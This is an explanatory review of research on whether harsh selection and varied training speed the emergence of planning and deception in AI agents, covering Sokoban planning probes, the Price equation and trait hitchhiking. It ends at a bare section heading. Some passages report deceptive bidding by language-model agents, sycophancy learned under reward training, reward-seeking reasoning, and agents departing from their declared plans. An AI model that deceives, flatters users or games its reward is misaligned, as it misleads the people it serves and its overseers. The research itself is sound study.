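# Harsh selection and the emergence of planning in multi-agent training

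## The question and the terms it uses

A harsh selection episode is a period in which few members of a population survive or leave copies, or in which resources suddenly become scarce or conditions suddenly worsen. Examples in nature include droughts and mass extinctions. Researchers also impose such episodes on bacteria in test tubes and on populations of artificial agents, which are programs that take in observations and choose actions. Researchers do not yet know whether agents with such a history acquire world models, planning or deception sooner than agents with an easier one.

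Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated a beach on which agents need water, energy and biomass, the material from which they make offspring. In a typical run, the agents that started inland died of thirst, while those in the sea multiplied on the food around them. Occasionally one wandered ashore, failed to find its way back and died, leaving its biomass on the sand. By step 50,000 this had nearly doubled the uneaten biomass on land, and the sea could no longer feed a large population. Almost every agent was dead by step 125,000, and the last died at around step 185,000. In another run, the agents had a compass. The population shrank similarly, but at around step 150,000 some survivors began walking inland to eat and back again to drink. They cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population stayed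 largely stable until the run ended at two million steps.

These survivors are clearly better at fetching food from land, but that doesn't mean they plan. Their networks have no memory, so each action depends only on what the agent senses at that moment, and a fixed rule such as "when low on water, head for the sea" would be enough to produce the round trip. The run also doesn't show that famine sped anything up, because Bejjani and colleagues varied the agents' senses, the terrain and the size of the world in their main experiments, but not the severity of the famine.

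### Policies, rewards and two ways to change a network

A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, a large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The beach agents have between 10,000 and 25,000 weights each, and a large language model has billions. A population is the set of agents alive at one time. A generation is one round of copying from parent to offspring, which for bacteria means one doubling.

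Reward is a number that designers assign to what an agent does, and training tries to raise it. Fitness is how successfully an agent leaves copies of itself. Many evolutionary algorithms compute a score and copy the highest scorers, so reward and fitness are nearly the same in them. Other systems have no score. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) describes a simulation in which an agent reproduces once it has kept its energy above a threshold for 140 time steps, and dies if its energy stays too low for too long. The population rose and fell sharply with the food supply, and it collapsed entirely in three of the five runs.

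Evolution changes policies by copying them with variation. An offspring receives its parent's weights plus a little random noise, and helpful changes become common because their carriers leave more copies. Gradient learning instead adjusts a single network. An algorithm calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the reward, then nudges all the weights in the better direction. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likens gradient learning to the development of a single organism, and natural selection to the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, copy or ban.

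The comparison is useful, but the boundary is not sharp. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, makes some of a model's outputs more common at the expense of others, and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the Price equation, a biologists' formula for how selection shifts the average of a trait, describes that process too. Evolution strategies blur the line from the other side. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, made 30 copies of a language model at each step, added different random noise to each and scored them all on a task. They then moved the original model by

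Δθ = (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

where εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Zᵢ is that copy's reward in standard deviations above or below the average copy, N is the number of copies and α sets the size of the step. For long stretches of training every copy did worse than the original, and the original kept improving anyway, because the copies' relative scores still indicated which directions were good.

An evolution strategy discards all of its copies at every step, so a high death rate does not by itself make selection harsh. Harshness depends on how much the discarded copies contribute to the next model. When Dailey and colleagues followed only the best of the 30 directions, the model still improved, but less than when they used the weighted average of all 30.

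### Four kinds of harshness

Scarcity means too few resources for all agents to survive or score well. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), for example, an agent loses 0.1 units of energy per time step and another 1.0 whenever it acts, and it gains 20 from eating a plant. An agent that always moves must therefore find a plant about every 18 steps to break even. If plants thin out so that the average search takes 25 steps, an agent must search somewhat better than average to survive.

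A bottleneck is a sharp fall in population size. Izutsu, Lake and colleagues (2024) point out in *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution* that it matters whether the survivors are a random subset or share some trait, such as resistance to a drug. In this report, the survivors of a bottleneck are random unless the text says otherwise.

A mass extinction removes most of the niches, or ways of life, in a population. Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015), in *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution*, evolved controllers for simulated robots and defined a robot's niche as the square of floor where it ended its run. Their extinctions emptied all but five randomly chosen squares. Biologists call an extinction a pulse if it is sudden and a press if it lasts long enough for populations to adapt during it.

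An unstable environment is one whose rules, rewards or cues change during evolution or training. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) defines a challenge as a change in the value of a policy relative to other policies. Both the weather and other agents can cause such a change. For example, a way of hunting loses its value once the prey evolve a countermeasure.

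A made-up example shows how differently these act. Take 1,000 agents on a beach, 100 of which turn back for water when thirsty.

- **A random cull.** Ten agents survive by lot. On average one of them is a returner, so over many repetitions the trait is no more common than before. But in about 35% of repetitions no returner is left, and the population has lost the trait until mutation produces it again. Change of this kind, through chance in who survives, is drift.
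- **A selective cull.** A drought kills half of the returners and 95% of the rest. That leaves 50 returners and 45 others, and the trait has gone from 10% of the population to 53%. This is selection.
- **A changed rule.** The sea turns poisonous. Nobody has died yet and there are still 100 returners, but turning back is now the fatal habit, and the deaths that follow will make it rarer.

Mass extinction doesn't fit neatly under any of these. If the beach is divided into 100 squares and an extinction empties all but five at random, a lineage confined to one square has a 5% chance of surviving, while a lineage spread over twenty squares has a 68% chance. Random extinction therefore favours lineages that spread, and Lehman and Miikkulainen built their hypothesis on this effect.

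Even when hardship does select, it may favor unimpressive traits. In *A Comparison of the Effects of Random and Selective Mass Extinctions*, Yedid, Stredwick and colleagues (2012) studied self-copying computer programs that earn resources by performing computations. Their strong pulse spared 4 of 3,600 programs at random, which is closer to a bottleneck in the terms above. Their strong press cut the inflow of resources a hundredfold for a long period. The programs that came to dominate during the press copied themselves quickly and did little else.

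Pressure can also act on agents that no longer change. *The Energy Society* (2026) put language-model agents in a simulated economy and cut the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round. After the cut, the larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, while the three small ones lasted to the end. The cut changed no weights, so the result is evidence about how finished models behave when work is short, but not about what scarcity would do during training. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* likewise separates selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist where no adaptation is possible.

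### Four meanings of "speed up"

The plainest meaning of faster evolution is that it takes fewer generations. Kashtan, Noor and Alon, in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, define speed as the number of generations that an initially random population needs to reach a given goal. Counting in days can give a different answer. Izutsu and colleagues grew populations of the bacterium *E. coli* for 150 days, diluting each one daily by a fixed factor and letting it grow back to the same size. A harsher dilution leaves more room to regrow, so the population goes through more generations per day, three at 8-fold dilution and about ten at 1,000-fold. Beneficial mutations began to spread on earlier days under the harsher dilutions, but those populations had also gone through more generations by the end, 1,500 at 1,000-fold against 450 at 8-fold. In the group's simulations with rare beneficial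 mutations, a successful mutation took over in fewer days when dilution was harsher, but the difference disappeared when they measured time in generations.

The resource that matters in training AI systems is usually compute, the amount of calculation a run needs. Generations and time steps are poor measures of it. Two million steps of the beach simulation took under an hour on one processor in the smallest world and about ten hours in the largest.

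"Speed up" can also mean a higher final level. Lehman and Miikkulainen use "accelerate" in this sense when they describe the effect of extinctions on evolution. Their robot populations ended with better controllers and higher evolvability, which they measured by counting the distinct behaviours that appeared when they mutated an agent. A team led by Csenge Petak and Lapo Frati also used the final level when they evolved digital organisms in 105 changing environments. Change helped some populations reach higher peaks of fitness and held others back. The conditions that produce the earliest gains do not always produce the largest ones. In Izutsu and colleagues' simulations with common beneficial mutations, the earliest takeovers came with dilutions between 300-fold and 10,000-fold, while the largest long-term gains came with dilutions between 32-fold and 300-fold.

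The remaining meaning is a higher chance that the ability appears at all. On the beach, agents with a compass learned the inland round trip in all four runs at each of the three largest world sizes, in three of four at the next size down, and in two of four in the smallest world. Average start times are misleading here because they cover only the runs that succeeded. The behaviour began at step 40,000 on average in the smallest world, against about 58,000 in a world 64 times its area, but the first figure leaves out the two small populations that never learned the trip. Bejjani and colleagues later compared 192 runs at two sizes with a method that accounts for the failures, and found the behaviour emerging at about six times the rate in the larger worlds. Harsh conditions can make the averages more misleading, because populations that are slow to find the behaviour die out before they do,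 and only the quick ones are left to average.

### Modelling, planning and deception

A world model is information inside an agent that predicts how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. Planning is forming possible courses of action, evaluating their consequences and acting on the result. Planning needs separate tests, because even a high score on the measures above does not show that an agent plans. Deception is behaviour that gives another agent a false belief, or withholds information from it, to the deceiver's advantage.

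Studies of deception need a particularly careful baseline. *Evolving Deception* (2026) asks whether deception in language-model agents is a fixed by-product of training or a strategy that stabilises under competition. Its agents bid against one another, and they scored above 0.84 on the study's measure of deception rate before any evolution. An experimenter who added competition and measured deception only afterwards would attribute to competition a behaviour the models already had. Elicitation, unlike evolution, means bringing out behaviour that a trained model can already produce, without changing its weights.

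Whether harsh selection produces planning or deception matters to people who forecast dangerous capabilities. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* considers it plausible that human evolution favoured deception and aggression, and warns that competitive training could favour them in AI systems too, for instance where several agents compete for a limited resource. If scarcity or repeated culling reliably produced planning or deception, a forecast based only on model size and computing power would predict those abilities too late. The forecast would need no such correction if harshness mostly produces hardy agents with good reflexes. The size of the correction depends on which kind of speed-up the evidence shows. Forecasting a date requires knowing how much compute is needed, while estimating whether a given training run will produce a deceptive agent requires knowing the chance that deception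 appears at all. A saving in generations helps with either task only if the forecaster also knows how much compute each generation takes.

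## What planning is, how it is detected and when it pays

The beach agents' round trips could have come from planning or from a fixed rule. Distinguishing the two requires a definition of planning based on how an agent chooses its moves, and a way to look for that process inside the agent.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use the three-part definition of planning given earlier, in which an agent forms possible courses of action, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on that evaluation. The definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, so it excludes an algorithm that simulates experience only during training to improve a policy that later acts without looking ahead.

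Earlier definitions of planning in reinforcement learning usually required an explicit world model, a separate component for predicting the environment. MuZero, a game-playing system, has one and uses it to search through predicted futures before each move. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predicts consequences somehow, so their definition can cover model-free agents, which learn from reward without such a component.

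A learned reflex maps what an agent senses directly to an action, and it can produce the same moves as a plan. For example, two agents might reach a fork where the left path is the shorter way home. One turns left because doing so there has repeatedly earned reward. The other imagines taking each path and picks the shorter one. If a tree falls across the left path in plain view, the planner turns right immediately, while the other agent probably keeps turning left until it learns better. But if fallen trees were common in training, the reflex may handle them too. With enough training, a reflex could match a planner in every situation an experimenter thinks to try, so footage of simulated hide-and-seek players barricading a door, for instance, can't show whether they plan. Theorems that link good performance to having a world model don't show this either, because an agent could have a world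 model and never use it to compare plans.

### Looking for a plan inside a Sokoban player

Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their version has four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent's network has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. It updates this memory three times before every move, and each update is called a "tick". After 250 million steps of model-free training, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had not trained on.

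An agent with a large stock of clever reflexes could still score that high without planning. Before looking for plans, Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store them square by square, because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends on its neighbours. For each square, the plan would answer two questions: from which direction will the agent next step onto it, and in which direction will the agent next push a box off it? Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could fill them in only after an episode ended.

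They then trained linear probes to read the answers from the agent's memory. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes weighted sums of a network's internal numbers. The smallest probes had only 160 weights, too few for the probes to solve the puzzle themselves. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw contents of the board.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because "never" is the right answer for most squares and a probe could score well by always giving it. Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score. For each answer, F1 combines the share of the probe's guesses that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. Macro F1 averages this over the five answers, giving rare ones the same weight as common ones, and a perfect score is 1. Averaging the published scores for each answer, for the final layer, gives these results:

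| What the probe reads | Agent's next step onto a square | Next box push off a square |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Memory, 3-by-3 patch | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Raw board, 3-by-3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

A wider view helps the raw-board probes a lot and the memory probes only a little, which suggests that the agent stores each square's answer at that square. The comparison between the two kinds of probe is somewhat uneven, though, because in this table a raw-board probe sees at most nine squares, while the memory at a single square can hold information from the whole board. The gap between them therefore shows that the memory contains information about the agent's future, but not that planning put it there.

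The method can also reject a hypothesis. Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent stores an ordered list of its future moves, up to ten steps ahead. Probes with 10,240 weights, which read a layer's whole memory, did only slightly better than the baseline, which suggests that the agent's plan is more like a map of routes than a list of moves.

To look for evidence that the agent evaluates its routes, the researchers tracked how the decoded routes changed from tick to tick. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met, which is called bidirectional search. In one level, the agent's first route sent a box down a corridor that the box would then have blocked. Over the following ticks, a longer, workable route replaced it. The agent also found another way round when the researchers added a wall across a planned route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut,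 the agent used it only in some levels.

Those are hand-picked examples, but two larger tests point the same way. In 1,000 episodes, the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plan became better at predicting the agent's later behaviour. The researchers also built 80 levels at each of four corridor lengths, in which pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target seals off a corridor with another box and target at its far end. To solve at least half the levels at a given length, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one at the next length, two at 10 squares and three at 14. This pattern fits a search that works its way along the corridor. It is hard to explain with a reflex, which has no obvious reason to need more time for a longer corridor.

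Finally, Bush and colleagues tested whether the stored routes guide behaviour. They made 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way round, and 200 in which it could push a box a short or a long way. They then altered the agent's memory by adding the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the final layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of levels, against 27.8% when they added random patterns of similar size. It pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of levels, against 4.1% with random patterns. The weakest result came from altering the first layer in the box levels, at 56.2% against 31.5%.

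Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The routes became readable over the same period in which the agent began to solve extra levels when given time to think. Together, these results show roughly how many training steps it took for planning to emerge, and an experimenter could compare that number between a harsh and a gentle training run. Bush and colleagues did not vary training conditions in this way, and they list the role of the environment in the emergence of planning as future work.

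Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed another network of the same design in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and identified much of its planning mechanism. Of its 96 memory channels, 59 hold routes. Erasing what those channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Some of the weights that connect the channels encode how each move changes a position, so the network has learned part of a world model. Obstacles put negative values into a route, and these values spread back along the route and delete it.

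Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the stored routes reflect the small penalty the agent receives for every step. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. This meets the definition of planning above, since before acting the network drops routes that would fail, though someone who thinks evaluation must mean comparing expected rewards could refuse to call it planning.

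It may soon be easy to run these tests on many agents. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban player and asked them whether it plans, but withheld the findings of Bush and colleagues. The research agents rediscovered 8.33 of the 11 findings on average, though not the bidirectional search. They did better at probing than at interventions, which is a weakness because interventions distinguish a plan from something that merely correlates with future behaviour.

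### When planning is worth its cost

Planning takes time and energy that an agent could spend on acting. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, worked out when the delay is worth it. Their agents can take "thought actions", which change the agent's internal state but earn nothing and leave the world as it is. Thinking in this model need not involve prediction, but the same accounting applies to planning. Each step of delay multiplies the value of later reward by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1. Thinking for k steps therefore pays only if

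γᵏ × (value of acting after thinking) > (value of acting now).

With γ = 0.9, one step of thought must increase the value of the resulting behaviour by at least 11% to be worthwhile, and five steps must increase it by at least 69%.

An agent with an optimal policy never stops to think, because thinking would only delay a move it already gets right. In a ten-position example, Hanna and Corrado started an agent with a bad default policy and a good one that it could reach by thinking. The agent first learned to think before moving, then to think only when far from the goal, and eventually stopped thinking altogether. In a stable world, planning could likewise appear during training and then disappear, and a test at the end would miss it.

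Hanna and Corrado also had to exclude negative rewards. If every action brought a penalty, an agent could learn to "think" just to delay the penalty. A pause by an agent trained under harsh penalties is therefore not necessarily evidence of deliberation.

The environment does not change while these agents plan, so their tasks are a poor model of being hunted. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) simulates a prey animal crossing a 15-by-15 grid to a safe square at least 14 moves away. A predator starts at a random position. It chases the prey 75% of the time and otherwise moves at random, and it is 1.5 times as fast as the prey on average. The prey survives if it gets to the safe square before the predator reaches it.

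Before each move, the planning prey uses a complete map and an accurate model of the predator's behaviour to simulate a tree of possible futures. Mugan and MacIver set the size of the tree at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 states. With four directions to choose from, even 5,000 states reach only about six moves ahead (4⁶ = 4,096), less than half the distance to safety. The habit-driven prey picks a route that has led to survival before, favouring those that have worked well, and follows it to the end whatever the predator does.

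The first set of simulations resembled open water, with no obstacles and a visual range of one to five squares. Prey that could see further survived more often and gained more from simulating additional states. But habit did about as well as the deepest planning, with no statistically significant difference at any visual range. The successful routes were nearly all alike and kept to the edges of the grid, so prey could learn one and repeat it.

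The second set resembled land. The prey could see the whole grid except where obstacles blocked its view. Mugan and MacIver generated 20 random layouts at each of ten levels of clutter, from empty to dense, and compared trees of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 states. Both the survival rate and the benefit of extra planning peaked at medium clutter, which works out to obstacles on roughly 8% to 15% of squares. Planning beat habit there (p < 0.0001), but the two did not differ significantly in emptier or denser layouts. The medium layouts had open patches next to patches of cover, rather like a savanna. Prey could hide behind obstacles or lure the predator around them, and the right route depended on what the predator did next.

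Planning needed long sight lines to have this advantage. When Mugan and MacIver limited the prey's view to one, three or five squares in the layouts with the most varied escape routes, planning did no better than habit with an unrestricted view. They also grouped the layouts by the natural habitats they resembled. Planning beat habit in the land-like group, but not significantly in the groups resembling coastal water or reefs and salt marshes. In the land-like group, prey that planned only when entering or crossing well-connected ground, and otherwise used habit, did not differ significantly in survival rate from prey that always planned.

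The comparison probably overstates the benefit of planning. Once the habit-driven prey sets off, it ignores the predator, and a trained reflex that responds to the predator's current position would be harder to beat. The predator also waits while the prey simulates, so the prey loses no time by planning. More importantly for harsh selection, the predator's speed and persistence stayed the same throughout, and no population evolved. The results show where planning would help an animal survive, but not whether it would help more against a deadlier predator.

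A made-up example shows why it might not. Suppose that 50 of every 100 prey survive a meeting with a predator by reflex. Planning saves 4 more for each move the prey has between seeing the predator and being within its reach. It also costs 10 lives per 100, say through starvation, because planning uses energy whether or not there is a predator around. If the prey sees the predator r squares away and the predator closes v squares per move, the prey has r/v moves to use. Planning pays if

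4 × r/v > 10, or r > 2.5v.

If the predator closes one square per move, the prey must see it from more than 2.5 squares away. This condition does not depend on how many prey would survive by reflex. The table starts with a predator seen from five squares away and then changes one thing at a time. The faster predator closes two squares per move, and only 30 prey in 100 survive it by reflex.

| World | Reflex survivors per 100 | Planning survivors per 100 | Ratio |
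|---|---|---|---|
| One predator, seen from 5 squares | 50 | 60 | 1.20 |
| Same predator, seen from 2 squares | 50 | 48 | 0.96 |
| Predator twice as fast, seen from 5 squares | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| One predator, then a disease that kills half of all survivors | 25 | 30 | 1.20 |
| Two predators, one after the other | 25 | 39 | 1.56 |

Selection for planning depends on the ratio in the last column. The faster predator kills 70 of 100 reflexive prey instead of 50, but it removes the advantage of planning because it leaves prey too little time to plan. The disease and the second predator are equally deadly to reflexive prey, but only the second predator strengthens selection for planning, because planning does not protect against the disease. A higher death rate therefore favours planning only if looking ahead could prevent the added deaths and prey have time to do it.

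The example's assumptions favor planning, because the benefit grows steadily with distance while the amount of computation stays fixed. In Mugan and MacIver's grid, looking seven moves ahead instead of six would mean simulating about 16,000 states instead of 4,000.

### Hard cases for the definition

An agent that replays a memorised route is not planning, even if excellent planning produced the route. Mugan and MacIver's habit-driven prey, for example, follow routes taken from the successful runs of the deepest planners. They choose among several routes by past success, without predicting how each would turn out given the predator's current position.

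Likewise, when a programming agent built on a language model fixes a bug, the fix alone doesn't show whether the agent reasoned its way to the solution or ran through a familiar routine. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) examined 21,120 runs of such agents under eight variations of the plan they were told to follow. Without an explicit plan, the agents fell back on workflows learned in training, which were often incomplete or overfitted. Adding sensible extra phases early in a plan could make results worse, particularly when they did not fit the model's own way of working.

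A fast heuristic, such as "predator on the left, run right", does not meet the definition of planning because the agent never considers an alternative. It may still be the better strategy, as it is for the prey that sees its predator from only two squares away. Planning may also be fast enough to fit into a single pass through a network. Bush and colleagues ran preliminary tests on a Sokoban player with no memory, whose network passes each view of the board through 24 blocks of computation before the agent acts. Planned box routes became easier to read from the network until about the tenth block, and the agent's own path until about the sixteenth. The beach agents' lack of memory therefore does not by itself rule out planning.

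A language model can also write out a plan and then do something else. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) scores how closely agents follow their declared plans, separately from whether the plan was good or the task succeeded, so an agent that faithfully follows a poor plan scores high. An agent that writes a sensible plan and ignores it has formed a plan and may have evaluated it, but the written plan is not evidence of planning because it does not guide what the agent does.

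The same model may still plan without writing anything down. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for internal representations of a future word that both cause the model to produce that word and shape the text leading up to it. They tested models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The models that planned represented a coming word such as "accountant" and therefore wrote "an" instead of "a" before it. This ability increased with size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tests for planning in a similar way, by suppressing an internal feature that encodes a later word and checking whether the output changes.

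Both tests require less than the definition used for Sokoban. They check that a model represents something it will do later and that this representation affects what it does now. Neither requires the model to predict the consequences of different options and choose between them, so a model could pass by settling on the first rhyme that came up.

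## Selection in evolving populations and in reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence on harsh selection comes from bacteria and from programs that evolve by mutation, whereas most capable AI systems learn from gradients. Evidence from evolution is relevant to gradient learning only if the two processes work alike in some respect. The Price equation describes both. George Price published it in 1970, and Soubki and colleagues derived it again for the training of language models.

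Biologists have borrowed in the other direction too. In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) treated selection as how a population learns about its environment. A lineage that is still adapting has lower fitness than one that is already adapted. They used a measure of this shortfall, called regret, to derive limits on how much information selection can gain. The limits apply however the environment changes, and they held in experiments with *E. coli*.

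### The Price equation

In biology, the members of the population are organisms. In Soubki and colleagues' version, they are all the outputs a model could give, each paired with the prompt that led to it. A training step makes some of these pairs more probable and others less so. The derivation uses four quantities:

- q is the probability of a pair before the training step.
- ω is the pair's weight, its probability after the step divided by its probability before. A weight of 2 means that the pair has become twice as common.
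- s is the pair's trait score, for example 1 if the output shows planning and 0 if it doesn't.
- Δs is any change in that score during the step.

The average trait level before the step is T = Σqs. After the step, each pair has probability qω and score s + Δs, so the change in the average is

ΔT = Σqω(s + Δs) − Σqs = (Σqωs − Σqs) + ΣqωΔs.

The new probabilities must add up to 1, which means that the average weight is 1. The part in brackets is therefore the average of ω times s, minus the average of ω times the average of s. That is the definition of covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Writing E for an average over the old probabilities gives the Price equation:

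ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs].

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when outputs that show the trait gain probability. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the members themselves, such as a mutation that makes an offspring differ from its parent.

Suppose that 20% of a model's outputs show planning, and that a training step gives those outputs a weight of 1.5 and the rest a weight of 0.875. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the share of outputs that show planning rises to 30%. Harsher selection, with weights of 4 and 0.25, gives a covariance of 0.6 and raises the share to 80%. But if no output shows planning, s is zero for every output, so the covariance is zero whatever the weights are. Only transmission can then introduce planning. For instance, if mutations turn one offspring in 1,000 into a planner in an evolving population without planners, transmission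 raises the share from zero to 0.1%.

Harsher selection therefore spreads existing variants faster but doesn't create them. Suppose one output in 10,000 shows planning. If the ratio between the two weights stays at its mild value, outputs that show planning become the majority after 18 steps, compared with four at the harsh value. If planning took 1,000 steps to appear, harsher selection would reduce the total from 1,018 steps to 1,004.

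A high death rate also does not guarantee a high covariance. In the earlier example of a random cull, 99% of the beach agents die, but the selection term is zero on average.

### Traits that hitchhike

The equation applies to any trait, including ones that nobody meant to select. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues call the equivalent in model training trait hitchhiking, where training makes a trait more or less common even though the reward does not explicitly target it. Planning or deception could spread this way if it accompanied high-scoring outputs.

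They ran three tests, all using group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a simplified form of it. In GRPO, a model gives several answers to the same prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

In the first test, Soubki and colleagues replaced the language model with a table of 512 prompts, each with 16 possible actions. Every action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward. They labelled some actions with a trait that had no effect on reward, and varied how strongly the trait correlated with quality. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when it accompanied high quality and less common when it accompanied low quality. The Price equation matched these changes exactly, as it must, because it is an identity in a finite table. The accuracy of estimates from samples is more informative, because a real language model only allows such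 estimates. With at least 64 samples per update, the estimated total change ended within 0.0052 of the true one. Smaller samples gave errors of up to 0.0244.

The second test looked at sycophancy, here meaning a tendency to go along with a user's suggested answer. Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control group trained without hints. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates. To measure sycophancy, the researchers showed the model each of 512 questions with two different wrong hints and checked how much more often it chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it.

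| Accuracy of hints in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The Price estimates came within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition, averaged over the three runs. Random guessing gets 25% of the questions right, so copying a hint beats guessing only if hints are right more often than that. Copying is still a poor strategy in the long run, because the models trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. Yet in one run the model settled on copying hints that were only 50% accurate. Selection favoured the shortcut that earned reward first, and the better skill never took over. Something similar could happen to planning if a simple reflex starts earning reward earlier.

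Copying a hint that is usually right earns reward directly, so the analogy with floppy ears is imperfect. The sycophancy test is therefore better evidence that rewarding correct answers can produce bad habits than that selection can produce useless traits as by-products.

For the third test, Soubki and colleagues looked inside a model with two billion weights while it trained on school-level word problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, in this case 32,768. They followed the five features that correlated most strongly with correct answers before training, the five that correlated most strongly with wrong answers, and five that correlated with neither. Over 20 updates, the features linked to correct answers generally became more active and those linked to wrong answers less active, with most of the change happening by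 the fifth update. The neutral features ended close to their starting levels. Across three runs, the correlation between estimated and measured changes per update was 0.98.

In that test, the researchers trained only the layers after the one they were measuring. This kept each feature's score for a given text fixed, so the transmission term was zero by design. It also excluded the case that matters most for planning, in which the same output's score changes during training. The Sokoban player of the previous section developed a planning mechanism inside its network during training, and a push that began as a reflex could later come from a plan. If planning means that internal process, the same push can score 0 early in training and 1 later, and the change counts as transmission. The example in which 20% of outputs "show planning" applies only to planning that an observer can identify from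 the output alone.

Soubki and colleagues also describe the equation as a way to account for changes rather than forecast them. Calculating the weights requires the updated model, so no one could have used the equation to predict which runs would become sycophantic.

Other work suggests that much of what reinforcement learning does to language models is select among existing patterns. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* reports that each reasoning pattern's success rate stays fairly stable during training, while the model changes how often it uses each pattern. Language models have usually read a great deal of human planning before reinforcement learning starts, so they already have planning patterns to select among, whereas the Sokoban player started with none. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes another way the starting point matters, which it calls rich-get-richer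 dynamics. Behaviour that is already common gets more chances to earn reward and so becomes more common still.

### Varied training and general strategies

A covariance can show that a trait spread along with reward, but not why it spread. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tested it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to get reward instead of simply doing the task.

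The reasoning behind this is easiest to see in an earlier toy model from the blog post *Physics of RL*. On each environment, the model's expected reward is

p × (reward when it reasons about reward) + (1 − p) × (reward when it doesn't),

where p is the chance that it reasons about reward. Training raises p wherever that kind of reasoning pays better. Meanwhile, both ways of working improve with practice. The post calls the ordinary way a "local skill", because it may be of little use in any other environment.

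If 10,000 training steps all go to one environment, a local trick gets 10,000 steps of practice and may become very good. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick gets only 100 steps, while a strategy that transfers perfectly still gets all 10,000. So even a strategy that was very rare at the start can win if the training is varied enough. In the post's simulations, which went up to 10,000 environments, each tenfold drop in the strategy's starting probability increased the number of environments it needed by about the same factor.

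The argument covers any way of thinking that is rewarded in enough environments, so it could apply to planning, but it rests on strong assumptions. The post lists several, including that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking and that gains from different environments add up. The general strategy must also get more reward than local skill on average and transfer at least as well. One commenter doubted that it always would, because reasoning saves a model nothing if the model must still learn every environment's tricks before the reasoning is useful. A footnote in the post makes nearly the opposite point, that general reasoning should win out more easily if it can draw on local tricks while the tricks gain nothing from it. For planning, both could be true in different settings. A Sokoban planner needs to know how boxes move before it can plan, but it then uses that knowledge on every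 level.

Measurements of reward-seeking in real models are mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that it grew during one training run, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3. In any case, the prediction is about variety rather than hardship, so varied but generous training should favour general strategies, while harsh but monotonous training should not.

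### Population-based training

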